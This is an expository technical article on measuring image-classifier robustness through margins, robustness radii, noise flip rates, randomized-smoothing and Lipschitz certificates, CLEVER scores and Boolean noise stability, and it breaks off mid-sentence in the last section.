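# Classifier robustness measured from outputs: margins, robustness radii and noise stability

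## The measures and the outputs they are computed from

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns "whale" or "turtle". A classifier's robustness is the extent to which the label stays the same when the input changes slightly. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) gives an example with two classes of image, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe, in which the vertical class is also brighter by an amount too small to see. A linear classifier can label all of these images correctly from brightness alone, but a shift in brightness that no viewer would notice changes its label. A classifier that uses the direction of the stripe is just as accurate, and the stripe has to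 be turned to change its label.

Researchers can study a classifier's robustness by feeding it inputs and examining its outputs. They can measure how far the top class's score leads the runner-up's, how far an input has to move before the label changes, and how often random noise changes the label. They can also analyse the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but this soon becomes infeasible for large networks, and people who reach a model only through an online service have no access to its weights.

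### What a classifier returns

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score as the label. The raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002 but doesn't change the label.

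The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. The boundary is flat for a two-class classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, whereas the boundaries of neural networks bend. A flat boundary is a straight line when the input has two coordinates, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane when it has more.

There are two standard ways to measure whether a change is "slight". The l2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, so changing one pixel value by 0.3 and another by 0.4 is an l2 change of 0.5. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, which is 0.4 for the same edit. The two can differ much more on real images. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Moving every number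 by 8/255, a common limit in robustness tests, is a change of 0.031 in l-infinity and about 1.74 in l2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an l2 change of 1.0 could shift one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

### Measures at one input

The *score margin* is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. If A is the top class at x and B the runner-up,

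m(x) = f_A(x) − f_B(x).

With logits of 3, 1 and 0 the logit margin is 2 and the probability margin is 0.73.

The *robustness radius* is the largest distance within which no change to the input changes the label. In symbols,

r(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) },

where δ is the change, ‖δ‖ its size in the chosen distance, and "inf" the smallest value, or the value that the sizes approach. Other names for it are the input margin and the distance to the decision boundary. Computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks in general, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, note. A search can still bound it from above. Whoever finds an input 0.3 away with a different label knows that the radius is at most 0.3, and a better search may bring the figure down further.

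A *certified radius* bounds the same quantity from below, with a proof:

R(x) ≤ r(x).

If a certificate guarantees a radius of 0.2 and an attack succeeds at distance 0.3, the true radius lies between the two. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact verification methods, which determine whether a label-changing perturbation exists within a given distance, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or give no answer. A conservative method may fail to prove this even when no such perturbation exists, so a small certified radius is weak evidence of fragility.

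The *flip rate* replaces the worst change with a typical one. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and ask how often the label changes:

q(x) = P[ label(x + ε) ≠ label(x) ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measure the complement, the probability that the label stays the same. They motivate it with two inputs that each have a misclassified point nearby. The classifier assigns the correct label to 99% of the neighbourhood around the first input and 1% around the second. A yes-or-no test for whether an adversarial perturbation exists gives the same result for both, even though an attacker would have to search for an error near the first input, while almost any small random perturbation causes one near the second.

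To estimate the flip rate, one draws many noisy copies of x and counts how many the classifier labels differently from x. The standard error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of copies, whatever the dimension of the input. Han and colleagues found that the estimate took around 10,000 copies per input to stabilize for small image networks. At a true flip rate of 2.3%, that many copies give a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points.

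*Sensitivity* is local too, but it concerns the scores and ignores the label. A common form is the length of the gradient of the score margin,

s(x) = ‖∇m(x)‖,

the rate at which the margin changes when the input moves in the steepest direction.

### Measures of a whole classifier

The measures defined so far apply to a single input. A classifier can have a radius of 0.9 at one photograph and 0.01 at the next, so describing the robustness of the whole model requires a rule for combining these values. Fawzi and colleagues average the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation over the data distribution. In the theory of linear classifiers, the minimum is more common. For example, Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, define the margin of a training set as the smallest margin of any example in it. For certificates, the usual summary is the certified accuracy at radius r, which is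 the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting wrongly classified inputs as zero.

The rule used to summarize the radii can change how two classifiers compare. Suppose one classifier has radius 0.5 at every test input, and another has 0.1 at half of them and 0.9 at the rest. Both have a mean radius of 0.5, but their minimum radii are 0.5 and 0.1. If all the labels are correct, the share of inputs with a radius of at least 0.7 is zero for the first classifier and one half for the second.

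The measures also need a convention for misclassified inputs. The robustness radius is the distance from an input to the nearest change of label, whereas Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, measure the distance to the nearest error. The two distances are equal if the classifier labels the original input correctly and small changes to the input do not change the correct label. If the classifier mislabels the original input, the distance to the nearest error is zero, but the robustness radius can still be large if the classifier gives nearby inputs the same wrong label.

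*Noise stability* describes a whole classifier from the start, because it averages over inputs. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, define it for a real-valued function f as

Stab(f) = E[ f(X) f(Y) ], with Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where X and Z are independent standard Gaussian vectors and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of X survives in Y. Shrinking X by ρ before adding noise gives Y the same distribution as X, which the flip-rate test, with its noise piled on top of a fixed input, does not do. If f returns only +1 or −1, the product is 1 when the two outputs agree and −1 when they differ, so the noise stability equals 1 minus twice the probability of disagreement. It is then a flip rate averaged over Gaussian inputs, on a different scale. Those inputs are random vectors and need not resemble any photograph.

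Sensitivity has a whole-classifier version for functions of bits. The *average sensitivity* is the expected number of single-bit changes that alter the output:

I(f) = Σ P[ f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ], summed over all bits i.

A function that copies its first bit has average sensitivity 1. The parity of ten bits, which indicates whether the number of ones is odd, has average sensitivity 10, because flipping any one bit changes it. Haris and colleagues stress that average sensitivity perturbs one coordinate at a time, whereas noise stability perturbs all of them at once. They also object that average sensitivity has no natural extension to real-valued inputs. Geometric influence, a substitute for smooth functions, averages the absolute slope along each coordinate and sums the results.

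### What access each measure needs

| Measure | Describes | Least access that suffices | Available from outputs alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score margin | one input | scores, one query | yes |
| Flip rate | one input | labels, repeated queries | yes, as an estimate |
| Robustness radius, upper bound | one input | labels, repeated queries (gradients speed up the search) | yes |
| Robustness radius, exact | one input | weights | no |
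| Certified radius, original classifier | one input | weights, or scores plus a proved limit on how fast they change | only with that further assumption |
| Certified radius, smoothed classifier | one input | labels, repeated queries under noise | yes, for a changed classifier and with a stated confidence |
| Gradient length | one input | gradients, or scores from repeated queries | approximately |
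| Average sensitivity | whole classifier | labels, repeated queries | yes, as an estimate |
| Noise stability | whole classifier | labels or scores, repeated queries | yes, as an estimate |

Gradients can be estimated from scores alone. The change in a score after a tiny step along one coordinate, divided by the step size, approximates the slope in that direction. Estimating the full gradient this way for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, one at the input and one for each of the 3,072 coordinates.

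Certificates are the exception in the table because a finite list of outputs alone cannot prove that the label stays the same everywhere near an input x. Even if a million queried points within 0.5 of x all get the same label, another function could match the classifier at every one of those points and switch label in a gap between them. One remedy is to add an assumption about the function, such as a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input. Establishing that limit for a neural network usually requires examining its weights.

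The other remedy is to change the classifier. Randomized smoothing takes the original model, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier that returns whichever label the base classifier gives most often under Gaussian noise. The certificate comes from p_A, the probability of that label, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the base classifier. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that smoothed classifiers, unlike standard networks, guarantee a link between the confidence of a prediction and its robustness. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) presents the certified radius as a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation that changes the smoothed classifier's prediction. The guarantee does not protect a user who keeps querying the base classifier.

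### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier takes inputs with two coordinates and has weights w = (2.4, 3.2) and constant b = −0.8. The score w·x + b is the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, so the label is A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. The length of w is √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4. At x = (0.5, 0.5) the score is 1.2 + 1.6 − 0.8 = 2, so the label is A and the logit margin is 2.

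How far away is the boundary? The vector w stands at right angles to it, so the shortest route from x runs straight against w. Each unit of distance along that route lowers the score by 4, the length of w, and bringing the score from 2 to 0 therefore takes 2/4 = 0.5. The route ends at (0.2, 0.1), where the score is indeed zero. In general

r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Under the l-infinity distance, both coordinates can move by the full amount at once. Each unit of distance then lowers the score by up to 2.4 + 3.2 = 5.6, so the radius is 2/5.6, or about 0.36.

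Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to both coordinates shifts the score by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖ = 0.25 × 4 = 1. The label flips when this shift is below −2. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. It rises from 0 to 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. The flip rate is Φ(−2), about 2.3%.

The calculation also runs backwards. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and returns the matching t. If an observer knows only that the label A survives the noise with probability p_A ≈ 0.977, the two-class smoothing formula gives

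R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5,

which is the true distance again, recovered from labels alone. Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds for every two-class linear classifier and every σ: smoothing changes none of its labels, and the certificate equals the exact radius. Ford and colleagues state the same relation in terms of errors. A linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 must have an error at distance 0.23.

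The distance from x to the boundary, 0.5, thus determines the radius, the flip rate at any σ and the smoothing certificate. Noise stability depends instead on the distance from the centre of the Gaussian inputs to the boundary, which is 0.8/4 = 0.2 here.

Doubling w and b doubles the logit margin at every input but leaves the sign of the score unchanged, so the classifier makes exactly the same decisions.

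| At x = (0.5, 0.5) | w and b | 2w and 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 | 4 |
| Probability margin | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Gradient length | 4 | 8 |
| Robustness radius (l2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flip rate at σ = 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Smoothing certificate | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ng and Ma use this rescaling to separate two meanings of "margin". The functional margin is the score multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1), so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. The geometric margin is the functional margin divided by ‖w‖, which makes it a distance. Rescaling can increase the functional margin without moving the boundary. A logit margin of 4 is therefore no evidence of more robustness than a logit margin of 2 without information about sensitivity. Sensitivity alone is not evidence of robustness either. In the linear case, the robustness radius is the margin divided by the sensitivity.

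With three or more classes, the runner-up by score may not have the nearest boundary, because each rival class has its own boundary and the score gaps can shrink at different rates. Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by 2 and a third class by 3. If the gap to the runner-up shrinks by 4 per unit of distance and the gap to the third class by 10, the boundary with the runner-up is 0.5 away and the boundary with the third class is 0.3 away. Ngnawé and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis of a network's last layer by assuming that all pairs of class weight vectors are equally far apart, so the class with the smallest gap also has the nearest boundary.

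### Where the measures separate

Many methods treat a neural network as linear near the input. DeepFool, which Fawzi and colleagues describe, searches for small adversarial perturbations. It replaces the boundary with a linear approximation, moves the input to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the label changes. Han and colleagues also use a linear approximation to estimate the flip rate. For two classes, their formula for the probability of keeping the label is Φ(m(x) / (σ‖∇m(x)‖)), where m(x) is the margin and σ is the noise level. The formula is exact for linear models, and for a quadratic boundary its error bound grows with the curvature and with σ. With more classes, a noisy copy may cross more than one boundary, so the estimator uses a multivariate version of Φ to avoid counting it twice.

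Curvature can also make the measures disagree outright. Suppose the region of class A in the linear example contains a small disc labelled B, with radius 0.01 and its nearest point 0.1 from x. The robustness radius falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Only about 0.07% of the noisy copies land in the disc, so the flip rate rises from 2.28% to 2.35%, a difference too small to detect reliably with 10,000 copies. The score margin at x need not change. The smoothing formula still returns about 0.497, which is correct for the smoothed classifier because the disc is too small to change its majority vote within that distance, but the base classifier switches to B inside the disc.

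The smoothing certificate can also be far smaller than the smoothed classifier's true robustness radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional base classifier that returns −1 on an interval around zero and +1 everywhere else. Let the interval run from −0.613 to 0.613 and set σ = 1. At zero, the base classifier returns −1 with a robustness radius of 0.613, but 54% of noisy copies fall outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns +1. It also returns +1 at every other input, because even fewer noisy copies fall inside the interval when the noise is centred elsewhere. Its true radius is therefore infinite, but the certificate at zero, which depends only on the 54%, is 0.1.

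## Proofs about score margins: when a gap in scores implies a distance

Margins entered machine learning as a way to predict how well a classifier would do on new data. A support vector machine separates two classes of training points with the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest point. Boosting builds a classifier from many simple rules that vote with different weights. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, defined the margin of a training example as the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any other label. They proved an upper limit on the error rate on new examples that gets tighter as more training examples have large margins. This helped explain why boosted classifiers often kept improving on new data after they had stopped making mistakes on the training data.

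That theorem covers new examples from the same source as the training data, not inputs that someone has altered to change their label. An input can have a large voting margin and a tiny robustness radius. Suppose ten rules all vote A when some measurement exceeds 0.5 and B otherwise. At 0.501 the vote is unanimous and the margin is 1, the largest possible value, but lowering the measurement by 0.001 reverses all ten votes. To turn a margin into a distance, we also need to know how fast the scores can change as the input changes.

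### Why a raw margin has no fixed meaning

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 have a logit margin of 2. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the probability margin is about 0.75. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the logit margin to 20 and the probability margin to almost exactly 1. Dividing them by 10, which is the same as setting the softmax temperature to 10, lowers the logit margin to 0.2 and the probability margin to about 0.07. As with the rescaled linear classifier, scaling the logits by the same positive factor at every input changes no label and no robustness radius.

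Support vector machines fix the scale of their scores by dividing by the length of the weight vector, and boosting does so by making the voting weights sum to 1. Ordinary neural network training does neither. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that the usual training loss, cross-entropy, pushes the true class's score as far above the other classes' scores as possible. Once a network labels all its training data correctly, scaling up the weights of its last layer reduces the loss further without moving the decision boundary.

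Comparing two inputs to the same network removes the ambiguity of scale, but the input with the larger margin can be closer to the boundary if the scores change more steeply near it. Margins may still correlate with distances over a test set, but this has to be measured. For proofs, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled slopes, concludes that a large margin gives no information about robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small.

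### The bound, step by step

Let A be the top class at x, and write g_j(x) = f_A(x) − f_j(x) for its lead over class j. The label stays A as long as every lead is positive. Suppose each lead has Lipschitz constant L, so that a change δ in the input alters it by at most L‖δ‖. Then

g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L‖δ‖ ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖,

where the second step holds because the margin m(x) is the smallest lead. The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is below m(x)/L, and so

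r(x) ≥ m(x) / L.

With a margin of 3 and L = 1, no input change smaller than 3 can alter the label. Multiplying all logits by 10 raises the margin to 30 and L to 10, so the margin divided by L is still 3.

Often the known constant applies to the whole logit vector and not to the leads, so that the l2 length of the change in the vector is at most L‖δ‖. The lead then shrinks fastest when the top logit falls by some amount a while a rival rises by some amount b. The limit on the vector requires a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that constraint a + b is largest when the two are equal, and it then comes to √2·L‖δ‖. The bound becomes

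r(x) ≥ m(x) / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this version in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Their proof also covers the case where a different class becomes the runner-up as the input changes, because the highest rival score can't change by more than the largest change in any single rival's score. With a margin of 3 and L = 1, the guaranteed radius is now 3/√2, or about 2.12. In the worst case, logits of 5 and 2 each move by 1.5 and meet at 3.5, and the l2 length of that change is about 2.12.

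The guaranteed radius is smaller if we know only that each logit separately has Lipschitz constant 1. The top logit could then fall by 1 per unit of distance while the rival rises by 1, so the lead has constant 2 and the radius drops to 1.5. Brau and colleagues give the general divisor of the lead for other distances. In l-infinity it is 2L, provided L is also a Lipschitz constant in l-infinity, because both logits can change by the full amount allowed at once.

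Tsuzuku and colleagues give a sharper variant for networks whose last layer computes weighted sums. If everything before that layer has Lipschitz constant L_sub, the lead of A over j has constant at most L_sub·‖w_A − w_j‖, where w_A and w_j are the two classes' weight vectors. Dividing A's lead over each rival by the bound for that rival and taking the smallest result gives the guaranteed radius. This covers cases where a third class has a lower score than the runner-up but a nearer boundary.

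None of these proofs uses the true label, so a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, a point Brau and colleagues stress.

### Local slopes and global slopes

A Lipschitz constant for the whole input space has to cover the steepest change in scores anywhere in that space. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this makes it a poor tool for ideal robust classifiers. Such a classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and sharp transitions between them, and the global constant depends only on the transitions, however far they are from x.

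Their theorem uses only the slopes near x. Pick a radius R and find the steepest gradient of each lead within distance R of x. The lead divided by that gradient is a safe distance, as long as it doesn't exceed R, because nothing is known about slopes outside the ball. The certified radius is therefore

α = max over R of min { R, min over j of g_j(x) / G_j(R) },

where G_j(R) is the largest value of ‖∇g_j(y)‖ among points y within R of x. A larger ball allows a larger answer but may take in steeper terrain, and the maximum over R settles the trade.

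Suppose the margin is 3, the gradients never exceed 2 within distance 1 of x, and a gradient somewhere far away reaches 10. The global bound guarantees a radius of 3/10 = 0.3. With R = 1, the local bound divides 3 by at most 2, which gives at least 1.5, but the result is capped at R, so the guaranteed radius is 1.

For linear classifiers the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the exact robustness radius. For other models G_j(R) is hard to compute because it is a maximum over infinitely many points. Hein and Andriushchenko derived upper limits on it for classifiers with Gaussian kernels and for neural networks with one hidden layer. Their local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. The same technique works in principle for deeper networks, but the amount of computation grows quickly because almost every path through the network has to be considered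 separately.

### How loose the bound is on an ordinary network

An easy way to get a global Lipschitz constant for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers, since the network's constant is at most their product. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1.

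The product is a valid upper limit, but it can be far too high. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they return the input unchanged. The true constant is then 1, but the product of the two spectral norms is 4. The product equals the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. For ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, the product is 1,024, so a margin of 3 certifies a radius of about 0.002.

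Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each step of the argument shrinks the certified radius. On an ordinarily trained small convolutional network, replacing the true global constant with the product of the layers' constants shrank the radius by an estimated factor of 39.9. Using the global constant instead of a local one shrank it by a further factor of 1.13. The remaining gap, between the local bound and the smallest label-changing perturbation that DeepFool found, was a factor of 1.82. They estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they could find, so the first factor may be overstated, but most of the loss clearly came from multiplying the layers' constants.

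Lipschitz-margin training computes the product bound L at each training step and adds √2·c·L to every logit except the one for the true class, where c is a number the user picks. If the network still gives the right answer after this addition, the bound certifies a radius of c. If c is too large, the best solution becomes a network that returns the same scores for every input.

With this training the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. This is slightly larger than 0.97, the median distance at which the DeepFool attack changed the ordinary network's labels.

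The gain was smaller on a 16-layer network for photographs of house numbers, where just over half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. The network's accuracy on unchanged images was 96.4%, against 98.3% for a network trained ordinarily with weight decay. Under an attack of l2 size 0.5, its accuracy was 55.1%, against 21.0% for the ordinarily trained network. This suggests that the network was more robust than the certificates could prove.

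### Networks whose margin is the certificate

A designer can also fix the Lipschitz constant in advance, instead of relying on training to lower it. A network made only of layers with constant 1 has a constant of at most 1, whatever weights it learns. Its margin divided by √2 is then a certified radius, which can be computed from a single query. With two classes and a single score, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score.

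Dividing an ordinary network's logits by its computed Lipschitz constant also produces a network with constant 1, but the certified distance stays the same because the margins shrink by the same factor. The design has to keep the scores as steep as the limit permits, because wherever the gradient of a two-class score is shorter than 1, the score grows more slowly than the distance to the boundary and the certificate understates that distance. Designers therefore favour orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm also brings its constant down to 1, but only vectors in the most stretched direction keep their full length.

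Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- A penalty in the training loss can push each weight matrix toward orthogonality. It costs little, but the matrices end up only close to orthogonal, so the constant is no longer strictly guaranteed.
- A formula can turn freely chosen numbers into an admissible matrix. For any square matrix θ, for instance, the matrix exponential of θ minus its transpose is orthogonal. Most published designs work this way, and the formula has to run for every layer on every training step.
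- The optimizer can move from one orthogonal matrix to another, so that the weights never leave the permitted set.

The standard attention layer used in transformers does not fit this scheme. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can still have margins close to zero everywhere, in which case its certified radii are correct but too small to be useful. Training therefore has to reward large margins explicitly. Certifying a radius of r for such a network requires the true class to lead by √2·r, so one common loss penalizes every example whose lead is smaller.

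*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the strongest published results in this family as of January 2026. The network avoids convolutions and is trained with an optimizer that keeps its matrices orthogonal. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels, and uses orthogonal matrices for the learned transformations. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, so the slope in each coordinate is 1 or −1.

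The table gives accuracies from Hu and colleagues, in percent. Cayley (2021), AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025) are earlier networks with Lipschitz constant 1. The radii are l2 distances of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Test set | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley Large | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
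| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

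An image counts as certified at radius 36/255 when the network labels it correctly with a margin of at least about 0.2. How the networks rank depends on the radius. AOL has the lowest accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images, but among the networks trained without generated images it has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. The radii are also small compared with the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255, which allows an l2 change of up to 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table.

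This approach has long been weakest on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger images. A LipNeXt model with about two billion parameters classified 57.0% of unchanged test images correctly and reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a second model of the same size for radius 1, which is commonly used in research on randomized smoothing. It classified 41.0% of unchanged images correctly and reached 22.4% certified accuracy. The only earlier Lipschitz network they list at that radius has 51 million parameters and reached 14.2% certified accuracy.

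Part of the improvement comes from model size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points.

### CLEVER: estimating the slope by sampling

Most classifiers in use are not designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating the local constant instead of proving a limit on it. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), is based on the local bound of Hein and Andriushchenko, which they extended to ReLU networks, but uses a statistical estimate of the steepest gradient in the ball.

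Sampling points near x, computing the gradient of the lead at each, and keeping the largest length tends to underestimate the maximum, since the sample is unlikely to include the steepest point in a space of thousands of dimensions. CLEVER uses extreme value theory to extrapolate beyond the largest length observed. A classical theorem states that if the suitably rescaled maximum of independent random draws has a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of them, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. Gradient lengths in the ball have a finite maximum if the function is Lipschitz, so Weng and colleagues fit this family and use its upper end as the estimate.

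For one input x and one rival class j, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 points at random from the ball of radius R = 5 around x.
2. Compute the gradient of g_j at each point by backpropagation and keep the greatest length.
3. Repeat for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its upper end, â.
5. Return g_j(x)/â, or R if the quotient is larger.

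The score for a change to any other label is the smallest of the scores for the individual rival classes. If the margin were 3, the largest of the 500 maxima were 1.9 and the fitted upper end were 2.0, the score would be 3 / 2.0 = 1.5.

On most of the networks that Weng and colleagues tested, the average score was below the average distance at which attacks succeeded, as a lower bound should be. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average l2 score was 0.072, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong search for small label-changing perturbations, succeeded at an average distance of 0.195. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the reverse Weibull distribution for almost none of the images. This result supports the extrapolation from the sampled gradients, but it can't rule out a small steep region that the samples missed.

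Comparing scores with attacks image by image is a stricter test. If an attack succeeds at a distance smaller than an image's score, the score is not a valid lower bound. On ImageNet, this happened for at most 4% of images with MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 15% to 25% with Inception-v3 in l2, depending on the attack's target class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small, but a certified radius must never exceed the true radius.

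Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, later added a version that uses curvature. Let b be the length of the gradient at x itself, and let a limit how fast the gradient can change nearby. After a move of length t the lead is at least m − bt − at²/2, and solving for the point where this reaches zero gives the radius

(−b + √(b² + 2am)) / a.

With a margin of 3 and a = b = 1, this is about 1.65. The first-order bound guarantees only 1.30 from the same information, because it assumes the steepest slope in the ball applies along the whole path. In practice, a also has to be estimated by sampling. On a CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was larger than the first-order score for 82% of images when the rival was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the rival was a random class.

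### The dispute over hidden gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the sampling can be defeated for any fragile classifier by rounding each input coordinate to one of 255 steps per unit before it enters the network. Ordinary images already use 8-bit values, so the rounding hardly affects how the classifier behaves. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and the classifier looks constant.

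The linear classifier with weights (2.4, 3.2) has a robustness radius of 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5). With the staircase in front of it, the label still changes at about that distance, but the estimated slope is zero. The quotient is therefore infinite, and the score is the cap, R = 5, which is about ten times the true radius.

Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp to answer the objection that CLEVER was never meant for a function with no Lipschitz constant. The new function is Lipschitz, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on one arbitrarily small. For a CIFAR-10 image the ramps would have to be very narrow, since the 512,000 sampled points contain about 1.6 billion coordinates in total. The theorem behind CLEVER still holds, but the function's true Lipschitz constant is enormous, so the resulting bound is close to zero. The error comes entirely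 from CLEVER's estimate of the constant.

He summarizes the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and adds that rounding inside a computer can cause the same failure by accident. For example, when a unit saturates, its gradient can become numerically zero, and the user gets a high score with no warning.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* replies that the score is a tool for people who can inspect the network. Weng and colleagues compute it from logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and get gradients by backpropagation. For a known staircase or similar preprocessing step, they use a substitute gradient. Since the rounded input nearly equals the original, they treat the rounding as if it had slope 1 and take the network's gradient at the rounded point.

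In a test of this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, the rival was the runner-up class. The average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with each colour channel cut to 3 bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the two masking steps no longer inflated the score.

This settles the case in which the evaluator knows where the gradients disappear, and Goodfellow had already accepted that the score might be reasonable in that case. His point about silent failures still holds, because the procedure doesn't detect masked gradients that the evaluator has missed. Both sides describe CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound, so even a high score doesn't certify a robustness radius.

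Someone who has only the classifier's outputs must also estimate each gradient by finite differences, which takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. The 512,000 gradients in the original settings would therefore take about 1.6 billion queries for one image, and the later experiments with 100 batches of 200 points would still need about 61 million. Weng and colleagues also concede that finite differences fail on a staircase, since a tiny step usually leaves the scores exactly as they were. A step wider than the stairs would recover the average slope, but the evaluator would have to suspect a staircase to choose it.

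## Proofs about noise stability: what agreement under noise says about a function

The margin bounds apply to one input at a time and require a limit on how fast the scores change. Noise stability, which needs no such limit, compares a function's outputs on random inputs with its outputs on noisy copies of those inputs. An exact formula relates the result to how complicated the function is, but the result doesn't give the distance from any particular input to the decision boundary.

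### Functions of bits

The formula is simplest for functions that take n bits and return one bit. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) mostly writes these bits as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. An example is a voting rule for two candidates, where each input bit is a vote and the output is the winner.

Draw x at random, with all 2ⁿ strings equally likely. Make y by flipping each bit of x independently with probability δ, which in this section is a probability and not a change to the input. Let ρ = 1 − 2δ. The noise stability of f is

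Stab_ρ(f) = E[ f(x) f(y) ].

The number ρ is the correlation between a bit and its noisy copy, because x_i·y_i is 1 with probability 1 − δ and −1 with probability δ. It falls from 1 when δ = 0 and the copy is exact to 0 when δ = 1/2 and the copy is independent of the original.

As with Gaussian inputs, the stability is 1 minus twice the probability p that the outputs disagree, so

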